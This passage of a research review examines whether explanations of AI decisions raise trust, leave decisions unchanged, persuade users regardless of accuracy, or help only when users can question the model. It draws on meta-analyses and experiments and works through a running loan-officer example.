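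Ribeiro and colleagues also think that an explanation can reasonably raise trust in a model that has just made a mistake. The image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one because of its fretboard, and they write that the explanation enhances trust by showing that the network was not behaving unreasonably. This makes sense if trust in the network is separate from trust in this one answer, which the user should still reject, but in practice a user may not separate the two.

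### What ninety studies found

Much of the later research addressed the simpler question of whether people report more trust in systems they find more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2. They call this moderate in the abstract but weak in the body of the paper. "Weak" is closer by a common rule of thumb, which treats 0.1 as small and 0.3 as medium.

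Suppose that 200 loan officers rate how explainable a model is and how much they trust it, and that both sets of ratings follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.2, about 56 of the 100 officers who find the model more explainable would also be in the more trusting half, compared with about 44 of the other 100. If the two ratings were unrelated, both numbers would be 50. The square of the correlation, 4%, is the share of the variation in trust ratings that is associated with explainability ratings.

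The studies' results also differ. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is chance. Their estimate of the size of those differences implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.4, depending on the system and its users. A bank could not tell from the average whether explanations would affect its own staff's trust.

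Even the average is hard to interpret. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires and 30 were qualitative. Interviews do not normally produce a correlation, and the paper does not make clear how it treated the qualitative studies when calculating the average. It does not list the 90 studies either, so other researchers cannot check. In the questionnaire studies, trust may also affect how understandable people find a system, because someone who already likes it may rate it highly on everything.

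The link between explanations and what people do is probably weaker still. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, trust had a correlation of a little over 0.4 with how often people followed the AI's advice. If explanations affected decisions only by raising trust, their correlation with following advice would be this figure multiplied by the correlation between explanations and trust, or less than 0.1.

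### Experiments with eggs, loans and houses

An experiment can show more directly whether explanations cause trust, because the researchers decide who sees them. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people try to soft-boil an egg in a virtual cooker by adjusting settings that an AI recommended. Each person did this without explanations and with one of three kinds (a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text). All three kinds raised reported trust. People also succeeded more often and needed fewer attempts with explanations.

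But these explanations showed which settings to adjust, and the rules and the text also gave ranges to try. Participants learned after each attempt how the egg had turned out. They may have trusted the system more because it had become more useful to them, which is a good reason but a different one from understanding how the system works.

Some of the evidence is much weaker. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports that average trust in loan-approval models was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with explanations that users could query. Only 15 people took part, with about four in each of the four conditions. They used two models, about 90% and 65% accurate. Sunny observes that people accepted even the less accurate model more readily when they could understand or challenge its reasoning. If a larger study found the same,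 it would count against the idea that explanations help people recognise a bad model.

In an experiment, Röber and colleagues measured trust by whether participants let an AI estimate house prices for them. Participants first worked through 40 houses and learned the true price of each, so even those without explanations could see how well the AI performed. They then saw the details of 30 more houses and chose whether to estimate each price themselves or leave it to the AI. Everyone started with 100 points and lost more of them the further an estimate was from the true price. A higher score improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

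People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations, but people who had seen SHAP scores or single-point counterfactuals did not. Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features for half of the houses. On those houses, the intervals made no significant difference either, and people in every group, including the one without explanations, left most of the estimates to the AI. People may need little persuading to rely on an AI when they know they lack information.

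Relying on the AI was usually sensible in this experiment because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But everyone used the same model, and Röber and colleagues point out that they would have had to vary its accuracy to learn whether the extra trust was warranted. People who had seen intervals might have relied just as heavily on a much worse model.

### Whether more trust is an improvement

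The main objection to this view is that more trust is good only if the system deserves it. An explanation that raised everyone's trust by the same amount would help users of a good credit model and harm users of a bad one. Atf and Lewis accept this and argue for making systems trustworthy instead of focusing on immediate trust. Distrust can also be useful. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

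Supporters can reply that a good system doesn't help people who refuse to use it, like the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides some evidence for this. When the AI's advice was right, people followed it 69.9% of the time without written explanations and 74.6% of the time with them, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With explanations, people also overrode wrong advice less often, but that 2.3-point drop could easily be due to chance.

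Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how much each kind of mistake costs. Taken at face value, the figures mean that explanations add 4.7 good decisions for every 100 pieces of correct advice and lose 2.3 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, and following wrong advice costs *k* times as much as rejecting right advice, explanations help when

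$$4.7\,a > 2.3\,k\,(1-a)$$

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, explanations help as long as the AI is right more than about a third of the time. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful, as it might be when a bank lends to someone who never repays, the AI has to be right more than 83% of the time.

The reply therefore works only if somebody already knows the system is good enough. A bank that has thoroughly tested its credit model could also earn its loan officers' trust by showing them how the model's past advice turned out, and a more polished screen might have the same effect. Explanations are a better way to build trust than either of these only if they help officers recognise when the model is wrong.

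## The view that explanations inform but change little

On this view, people usually learn something about the model from an explanation but make the same decision they would have made without it. A loan officer, for example, may learn from a bar chart that the model weighed credit history heavily, and still approve or reject the same loans.

Many researchers find this disappointing, because they developed explanations to improve decisions. Others think people should be able to see how a model works, whether or not seeing this changes their decisions.

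### The case for knowing how a model works

Rudin wants people to be able to judge whether a model deserves their trust, and considers post-hoc explanations a poor basis for that judgment. If an explanation agrees with an opaque credit model 90% of the time, a loan officer can't tell which cases make up the other 10%. So, Rudin argues, the officer can't know whether to trust the explanation or the model. With a readable model, the officer can see the calculation.

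The officer may then decide to trust the model less. *Contextual Trust* (2023) points out that a perfectly good explanation can give someone an obvious reason for distrust. COMPAS, the risk score that US courts use, does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know the score leaves it out. If the model were readable, they could see the omission and rely on the score less when the crime was unusually serious.

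Understanding a model can also help before anyone uses it to make a decision. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they found problems in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. An experiment that gives loan officers a finished model and counts their correct decisions would not measure this benefit.

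Lipton questions the argument that models should be readable so that people can trust them. If trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, people should be able to trust a sufficiently accurate model based on its results, without interpreting it. But people may want more than accuracy. In Lipton's example, we might trust a model to predict crime accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data.

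*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people can instead learn when to rely on an opaque model by interacting with it. It also cites evidence that people sometimes trust a transparent model too much, even when it performs worse than an opaque one. This evidence is a more serious problem for Rudin's position, because people who can read a model for themselves may still judge it badly.

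### Pricing apartments with a readable model

An early set of experiments tested whether people use a readable model more wisely. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate New York City apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

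In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had learned something about how it worked. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because on average the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

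The researchers also included an apartment that the model was bound to price far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the formula had the information to work this out, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, had the same result.

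Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the cause was information overload, since people with so many numbers on the screen may have paid less attention to the apartment and missed its odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's errors. In a fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the price less when there was no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one.

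Overload is plausible, but these results don't settle whether it was the cause. The warning told people exactly what to look at, so it would also have helped if the formula had made them complacent rather than overwhelmed. If too many numbers were the problem, people shown the eight-feature formula should have been clearly worse at catching the error than people shown the two-feature one, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features. On ordinary apartments, however, the longer formula led to the worst estimates in the first two experiments.

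The formula was very useful to the researchers themselves. They read it, noticed that it put too much value on bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that flaw. An auditor could find weaknesses in a credit model the same way, even if loan officers with a queue of applications did not.

### How much explanations improve decisions

These experiments tested one kind of model on one task, with participants who were not property experts. Haag combined results from 27 articles, most of them about post-hoc explanations, to estimate how explanations affect decisions more generally. The analysis covers classification tasks, in which each decision is either right or wrong, and compares separate groups of people within the same experiment. It leaves out experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, so it measures how good people's decisions were, not what they learned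 about the model.

Haag reports the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average:

| Comparison | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no AI (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

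Suppose loan officers working alone judge 65 out of 100 applications correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A gain of 0.52 standard deviations would mean about five more correct decisions per 100, and a gain of 0.09 would mean about one more. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI advice and explanations would do better than about 70% of people working alone, but better than only about 54% of people who had the advice without explanations. If explanations made no difference, the last figure would be 50%.

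The two gains come from overlapping but different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other would not show exactly how much the AI's answer contributes. But the answer evidently accounts for most of the benefit.

Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which depends, for example, on whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random or excluded any afterwards. The average gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain is 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit, and even the top of the confidence interval, 0.15, would mean only one or two more correct decisions per 100 for the loan officers.

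The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain for feature attributions was significant on its own, but this doesn't show that they work better, since the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task. For example, a counterfactual might help someone explore how a decision could change but be little use to someone sorting cases quickly.

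### Comparisons across many human-AI experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, also found little benefit from explanations. People with AI help did better than people working alone by 0.62 standard deviations when the AI gave explanations and by 0.65 when it did not, a difference that was not significant. The researchers suggested that their field pay less attention to explanations.

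This is weaker evidence than Haag's because it mostly compares different experiments. For instance, if researchers tend to add explanations on harder tasks, the comparison could hide a benefit.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations mattered much less than whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one study they discuss, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI. If so, knowledge of lending may help a loan officer catch the model's errors more than a chart of how the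 model works.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reached a different result in their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI (chatbots and other systems that produce text or images). People gained more from working with these systems when the AI provided an explanation, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002).

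The researchers call this comparison exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone. A chatbot's explanation can contain facts and arguments about the problem, so it may help people with the task without telling them much about the model. The evidence that explanations add little is therefore strongest for models that classify cases, and the question is more open for generative AI.

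### How long people look at explanations

Explanations can't change many decisions if people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust, but were surprised by how little time participants spent on the explanations. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

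Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer to show they were paying attention, but 87% of those who saw it did not follow it.

Spillner and colleagues came to doubt the test behind that figure. They had put the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. When the AI disagreed with them, giving them something to resolve, they took about twice as long over their final choice as when it agreed.

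Final choices that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people hesitated over the harder cases. Skipping an explanation can be a sensible way to save time when the answer seems clear. But it also means that an officer who makes the same mistake as the model is unlikely to catch it by reading the model's reasons.

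### What a small average can hide

The gain of 0.09 is an average, and an earlier, smaller analysis suggested that explanations might help a great deal in some settings and do as much harm in others. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found an average gain of 0.07 over AI advice alone across nine articles. But they estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. For the loan officers, that would mean anything from about six fewer correct decisions per 100 to about seven more.

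Such wide swings between experiments look less common in Haag's larger collection. About half of the variation in its results reflected real differences between studies, but most of those differences came from five of the 68 estimates. Without those five, the share fell to 15%, and the average gain was still only 0.10. Removing the most extreme results will always make the rest look more alike, and the five may come from settings where explanations do matter. Still, the effect on accuracy seems to be small in most of the remaining experiments.

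Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single experiment. Suppose the officer and the credit model disagree on 40 files, and the model is right on 20 of them. An explanation persuades the officer to accept the model's advice on five more files where the model is right and five more where it is wrong. Ten applicants get a different decision, but the officer's accuracy stays the same. Haag's analysis measures only accuracy, so it can't distinguish this officer from one who ignored the explanation.

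Something similar happened in the student experiment. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, both texts and bar charts made the participant significantly more likely to switch to its answer. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the texts switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. Their RAIR and RSR add up to 1.03, barely above the 1 they would have scored by switching equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. People with AI experience who read the same texts switched less often, 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, for a sum of 1.14. These groups are small, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the difference between them. But the texts clearly changed many decisions, so the claim that explanations change little is better supported for people's accuracy than for their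 decisions.

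## The view that explanations persuade

If explanations can change people's decisions without making those decisions more accurate, people may be responding to being given a reason, whether or not it is a good one. A loan officer who sees a well-written explanation next to a recommendation may take it as a sign that the model is competent and accept the recommendation. The explanation would then have much the same effect whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

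People who think explanations build trust also expect users to follow more advice, but mainly when the advice is right. Researchers can distinguish the two views only if they include enough wrong advice in an experiment and measure separately how often users follow it.

### Explanations with no content

Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. In an early study, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty reasons have a similar effect when software gives them. Thirty people, in three groups, used a prototype app that gave nutritional recommendations. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw "placebic" explanations, which looked like explanations but conveyed no information. A placebic explanation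 for refusing a loan might be that the model recommends refusal because its algorithm has assessed the application.

The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also measured how people felt about the app, which does not show whether they would follow bad advice from it.

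### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In almost all of them, the AI was better at the task than the people it advised. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. Anything that made these people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, including an explanation that merely sounded good.

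They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person. Across three tasks, 1,626 people judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. The explanations were highlights of influential words in the reviews and written arguments for an answer to the law-school questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence level, but no explanation.

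People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. The explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

A pilot experiment with 150 people suggests how this happens. Some participants saw only the words that supported the AI's answer highlighted, while others also saw the opposing words highlighted in a different colour. One review began favourably but did not end that way, so someone who saw only the favourable words highlighted could stop reading after the first sentence and miss the ending. Highlighting both sides made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but their overall accuracy was lower than when only the supporting words were highlighted. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing the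 opposing words only when the AI was unsure of its answer, but this did not significantly improve people's decisions either.

### Why people might find a reason convincing

Fluency is one of several reasons researchers have suggested for why explanations persuade. Good prose is easy to take in, and a reader may treat that ease as a sign that the reasoning is sound. Language models write equally good prose for right and wrong answers, so the quality of the prose is little evidence that an answer is right. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes research in which a language model put LIME's scores into words. The summaries made the explanations sound more plausible without making them more transparent.

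A rationale can also persuade because it fits the facts. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) ran an experiment in which one person tried to shape how another interpreted objective information. The stories shifted beliefs, and their fit with the facts was a major reason. The storytellers anticipated this and tailored their stories to fit. A loan application usually contains some facts that support approval and others that support refusal. A rationale can cite two missed payments to recommend refusal, or four years in the same job to recommend approval. The officer can confirm that every statement is true and still not know whether the recommendation is right.

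Another proposed cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named it in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. A loan officer who reads a model's rationale never has to write such an explanation, so they can go on feeling that they understand. He et al. suspect that this illusion caused the overreliance in their loan experiment, which was worse when people could chat with an assistant run by language models.

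Researchers can test for the illusion directly by comparing how well people think they understand a model with how well they actually do. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident that they understood the charts but missed most of the planted problems.

Finally, people may read an explanation instead of checking the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) applies dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions with quick mental shortcuts and only sometimes reason carefully. Comparing a model's explanation with an applicant's file takes effort, while accepting the model's answer because it comes with an explanation takes very little. This could explain how explanations influence people who hardly look at them, like many participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, since a glance is enough to notice an explanation but too short to evaluate it.

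### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

A field experiment tested written rationales on real applications. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for projects that address social problems, and its screeners reject about half of the entries before outside judges see them. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues took 48 of the 531 proposals in a 2024 competition on access to healthcare and gave them to 228 screeners. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

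OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed each proposal on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the project had at least a prototype. The other two were matters of judgment, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with recommendations and a rationale of about 200 words. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in all.

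Without AI, screeners made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. This rose to 73% when they saw its recommendations and 75% when they also saw its rationales. The rationales seem to have added little, but the average hides where they mattered:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without AI | With recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
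| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Only the last row shows a significant difference between the two AI conditions. A screener can look up whether a project has a prototype, but not whether a proposal is good enough. The rationales changed the most decisions where screeners had the least to check them against, and their effect was as large for MIT Solve's own screeners as for students.

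Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the latest version of the working paper, GPT-4's recommendations improved the screeners' decisions when given alone but not when given with rationales. The rationales made screeners more likely to follow GPT-4's rejections, including wrong ones, and substantially increased the number of proposals they rejected against an expert panel's judgment.

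In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the researchers reported that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. In the latest version of the paper, only recommendations without rationales have a clear benefit. But in every version, adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions.

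"Wrong" means that the screener disagreed with the panel, since nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded. The direction of the errors also reflects how the researchers set up GPT-4, which they made strict enough to reject more than half of the proposals, as MIT Solve wanted. GPT-4 passed only 42%, while screeners working alone passed 68%. Most disagreements were therefore about proposals that GPT-4 recommended rejecting, so persuasion mostly led to more rejections. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the research, the rationales also led screeners to pass fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. This trade-off may suit a bank looking for fraud better than a competition looking for unusual ideas.

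Lane and colleagues conclude that the rationales worked "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The early version of the paper contains some indirect evidence for this. Screeners took about as long over each proposal with rationales as without, although they had more to read, so they must have skimmed the rationales or spent less time on the proposal. Among screeners who had rationales, those who clicked around the screen more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it rejected a proposal on factual grounds, but this pattern did not appear for matters of judgment. Someone who already disagrees with the AI may click more in search of evidence, so the pattern does not prove that checking leads people to resist bad advice.

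### Making the rationale more persuasive

If fluent, forceful writing changes people's minds, a more persuasive rationale should change more of them. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw a rationale in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it.

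The neutral rationales had the clearest effect, although the researchers had predicted that people would follow the AI more as the rationales became more persuasive. People who saw neutral rationales followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The increase for the persuasive style was of borderline significance, and the extreme style seemed to have less effect than either. The extreme rationales often used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off, and people who saw them took much longer to decide.

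This result counts against the simplest version of the fluency explanation, because a plain reason was at least as effective as strong rhetoric at getting readers to follow the AI. The result fits better with the idea that people treat being given a reason as a sign of competence, which Eiband and colleagues' work on placebic explanations also suggested.

None of the styles significantly changed how accurate people's decisions were. When Marusich and colleagues separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, rationales had increased people's agreement with the wrong predictions at least as much as with the right ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall increase in reliance. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had a chance to notice the AI's mistakes. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years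 to find out whether a borrower repays.

An explanation can also seem convincing without changing a decision. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2025), *Tell me a story!*, in which people found written accounts of SHAP scores more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. The written accounts also helped people understand the model but did not affect whether they agreed with it. Experiments that only ask people how convincing an explanation is may therefore overstate how much it persuades them.

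Length seems to matter as well as style. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even though those answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording of an explanation can therefore inform people as well as mislead them, provided the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

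### When persuasion improves decisions

Someone who wants better decisions may not object to persuasion. If the model is usually right, an officer who follows it more often will make fewer mistakes, even if the explanation only made the model look competent.

Whether this works depends on how accurate the model is compared with the officer. Suppose that the model would get 80 of 100 loan files right and the officer, working alone, 65. Suppose also that they disagree on 35 files, with the model right on 25 of them and the officer right on 10. If an explanation persuades the officer to accept the model's answer on an extra fifth of both kinds of disagreement, it corrects five mistakes and causes two, for a gain of three correct decisions.

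In general, if *a* is the model's accuracy, *h* is the officer's accuracy before seeing the advice, and the explanation makes the officer give way on an extra share *d* of disagreements, whether the model is right or wrong, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = d\,(a - h)$$

With the same model and explanation, an officer who is right 80% of the time would gain nothing, and one who is right 90% of the time would make two more mistakes per 100 files. The formula also accounts for the findings of Bansal and colleagues, who made the AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Because *a* − *h* was close to zero, explanations that persuaded people equally of right and wrong answers could not have improved their accuracy.

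Persuasion could also explain the small average benefit that Haag found for explanations. If the AI was more accurate than the participants in most of those experiments, explanations could have produced a small gain by persuading participants to follow it more often, without helping anyone recognise a mistake.

The accuracies that matter are those in cases where the explanation changes someone's mind. GPT-4 might have been better than MIT Solve's screeners at checking whether a project had a prototype, but its rationales influenced the screeners on matters of judgment, where it might have been worse. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally costly, which is rarely true in lending.

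A bank also has to know that the model is still better than its officers. Suppose a recession makes the credit model much less accurate. Its rationales can be just as fluent as before, and the officers will keep deferring to them. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, their trust is unwarranted.

Even when persuasion helps, it can only bring the officer closer to the model's accuracy. An officer who always accepted the model's advice would get 80 files right, the same as the model. Bansal and colleagues make this point about the earlier experiments, where people would have done better to leave the decision to the AI. To beat the model, the officer has to accept its advice on the 25 files where only the model is right and reject it on the 10 where the model is wrong.

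Explanations can sometimes help people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. In a law-exam experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers than people who saw only its predictions. They also rejected more of its wrong answers, whereas persuasion alone would have made them reject fewer.

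## The view that users must be able to question the model

Explanations rarely help people tell right advice from wrong, and some researchers think this is because users can't question the model. On their view, explanations will help only when users can ask questions, change inputs or correct the model. A loan officer who doubts a colleague's advice can ask why the colleague would refuse this applicant after approving a similar one last week, or whether a slightly higher income would make a difference. When the advice comes from a model with only a bar chart or a written rationale, the officer can only accept or reject it.

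### How people explain things to each other

The case for this view draws on research about how people explain things. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and argues that AI researchers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of an alternative they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. They expect to hear the one or two causes that matter to them, not a complete list, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. People also explain things in conversation, and the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes.

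Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that identifies spiders, insects and similar animals in photographs. A user asks why it labelled one animal a spider instead of a beetle, and learns that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The user asks how the system determined the number of legs, and it highlights the ones it counted. The user then points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and learns that the system can only classify arthropods, an important limit that was not apparent from the first answer.

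The designer of a fixed chart has to choose what to compare the applicant with before anyone has asked a question. SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, but the officer may have a different comparison in mind. Suppose the bank uses its original formula, and last week it approved a person who also earned 30,000 and had missed two payments, but had spent seven years in the same job. That person scored 6 − 6 + 3.5 = 3.5, while this week's applicant scored 2. If the officer asks why the bank treated them differently, the only reason is time in the job. The SHAP chart has no bar for time in the job, because this applicant's four years are average.

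Miller's survey is good evidence that a single chart will often fail to answer the user's question. It is weaker evidence that conversations with software will improve decisions, since most of the research was about people explaining things to each other. Miller also notes that people are biased in which causes they select, so a system that closely imitated human explanation might become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

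### Changing the inputs

The simplest way to question a model is to change an input and run it again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes free software from Google that lets people do this without writing code. The user loads a trained model and some data, picks one case, edits any of its values and reruns the model to see the new score and how much it changed. The tool can also find the most similar case that received the opposite prediction, and plot how the score changes as one input varies.

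One of their examples shows why a single question may not be enough. A neural network predicted from census data whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. A plot over the whole range of capital gains showed that the network treated small gains as a sign of a low income and large gains as a sign of a high one, while zero did not necessarily indicate either. For one person, raising capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 moved the score for a high income from 0.336 to 0.991. That result alone would suggest that the network simply treats larger gains as a sign of a higher income, but the most similar person with a high-income prediction had no capital gains.

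Wexler and colleagues report three cases in which users discovered something unexpected. In one case, a researcher at a large technology company noticed that changing one feature never affected the predictions of a model already in use, and traced this to a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model. In another, an engineer comparing two health models found that the code preparing the data for one of them had swapped patients' first and last measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data.

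In the third case, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on records of police stops in Boston to predict whether an officer would search or frisk the person. As the students expected, age, gender and race mattered. But when they took a given stop and looked for the most similar one with the opposite prediction, often the only difference besides the date and time was which officer was involved. They had not planned to study the officers much. The finding describes their model, which may have used an officer's identity as a stand-in for something missing from the records.

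These cases show that the tool can expose faults, but not how often it does, because the researchers had no comparison group and chose which cases to report. The users also had technical training. Wexler and colleagues had hoped to reach journalists and activists as well, but found that people needed some experience with machine learning.

### A loan officer tests a suspicion

A loan officer could use the same method on a single application. Suppose the bank again applies the 4-point penalty to low earners who have missed more than one payment. The officer sees only the SHAP chart and doesn't know about the penalty, but suspects that the bank penalizes low earners more than other people for missed payments.

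The officer first asks what the score would be with one missed payment instead of two. It rises 7 points, from −2 to 5. The officer then asks the same question about an otherwise identical applicant who earns 40,000, whose score rises only 3 points, from 4 to 7. This confirms the officer's suspicion. To find where the difference begins, the officer restores the second missed payment and tries several incomes. The last column gives the results at the second bank described earlier, which has no penalty but produces an identical chart for this applicant.

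| Income entered | Score at this bank | Score at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −2 | −2 |
| 32,000 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 34,000 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| 35,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 36,000 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

At this bank, raising income from 34,000 to 35,000 adds 4.2 points and turns a refusal into an approval, while at the second bank it adds 0.4 points and doesn't change the decision. The officer now has a reason to check the applicant's payslips, because the model would approve the loan if regular overtime brings the real income to 36,000. The officer can also ask the bank's analysts whether people just below 35,000 default so much more often than people just above it.

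The answers are exactly what the model would output for each version of the file. But they don't show whether the penalty is justified, which depends on how borrowers behave. What the officer learns also depends on the questions asked. An officer who had asked only about years in the job would have seen the score rise by half a point for each extra year, and might have concluded that the model was working sensibly.

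### Asking in ordinary language

Users also have to know which method answers their question. In their loan experiment, He and colleagues addressed this by giving participants a menu of questions. For example, participants who chose the question about the smallest change that would reverse the prediction saw a counterfactual.

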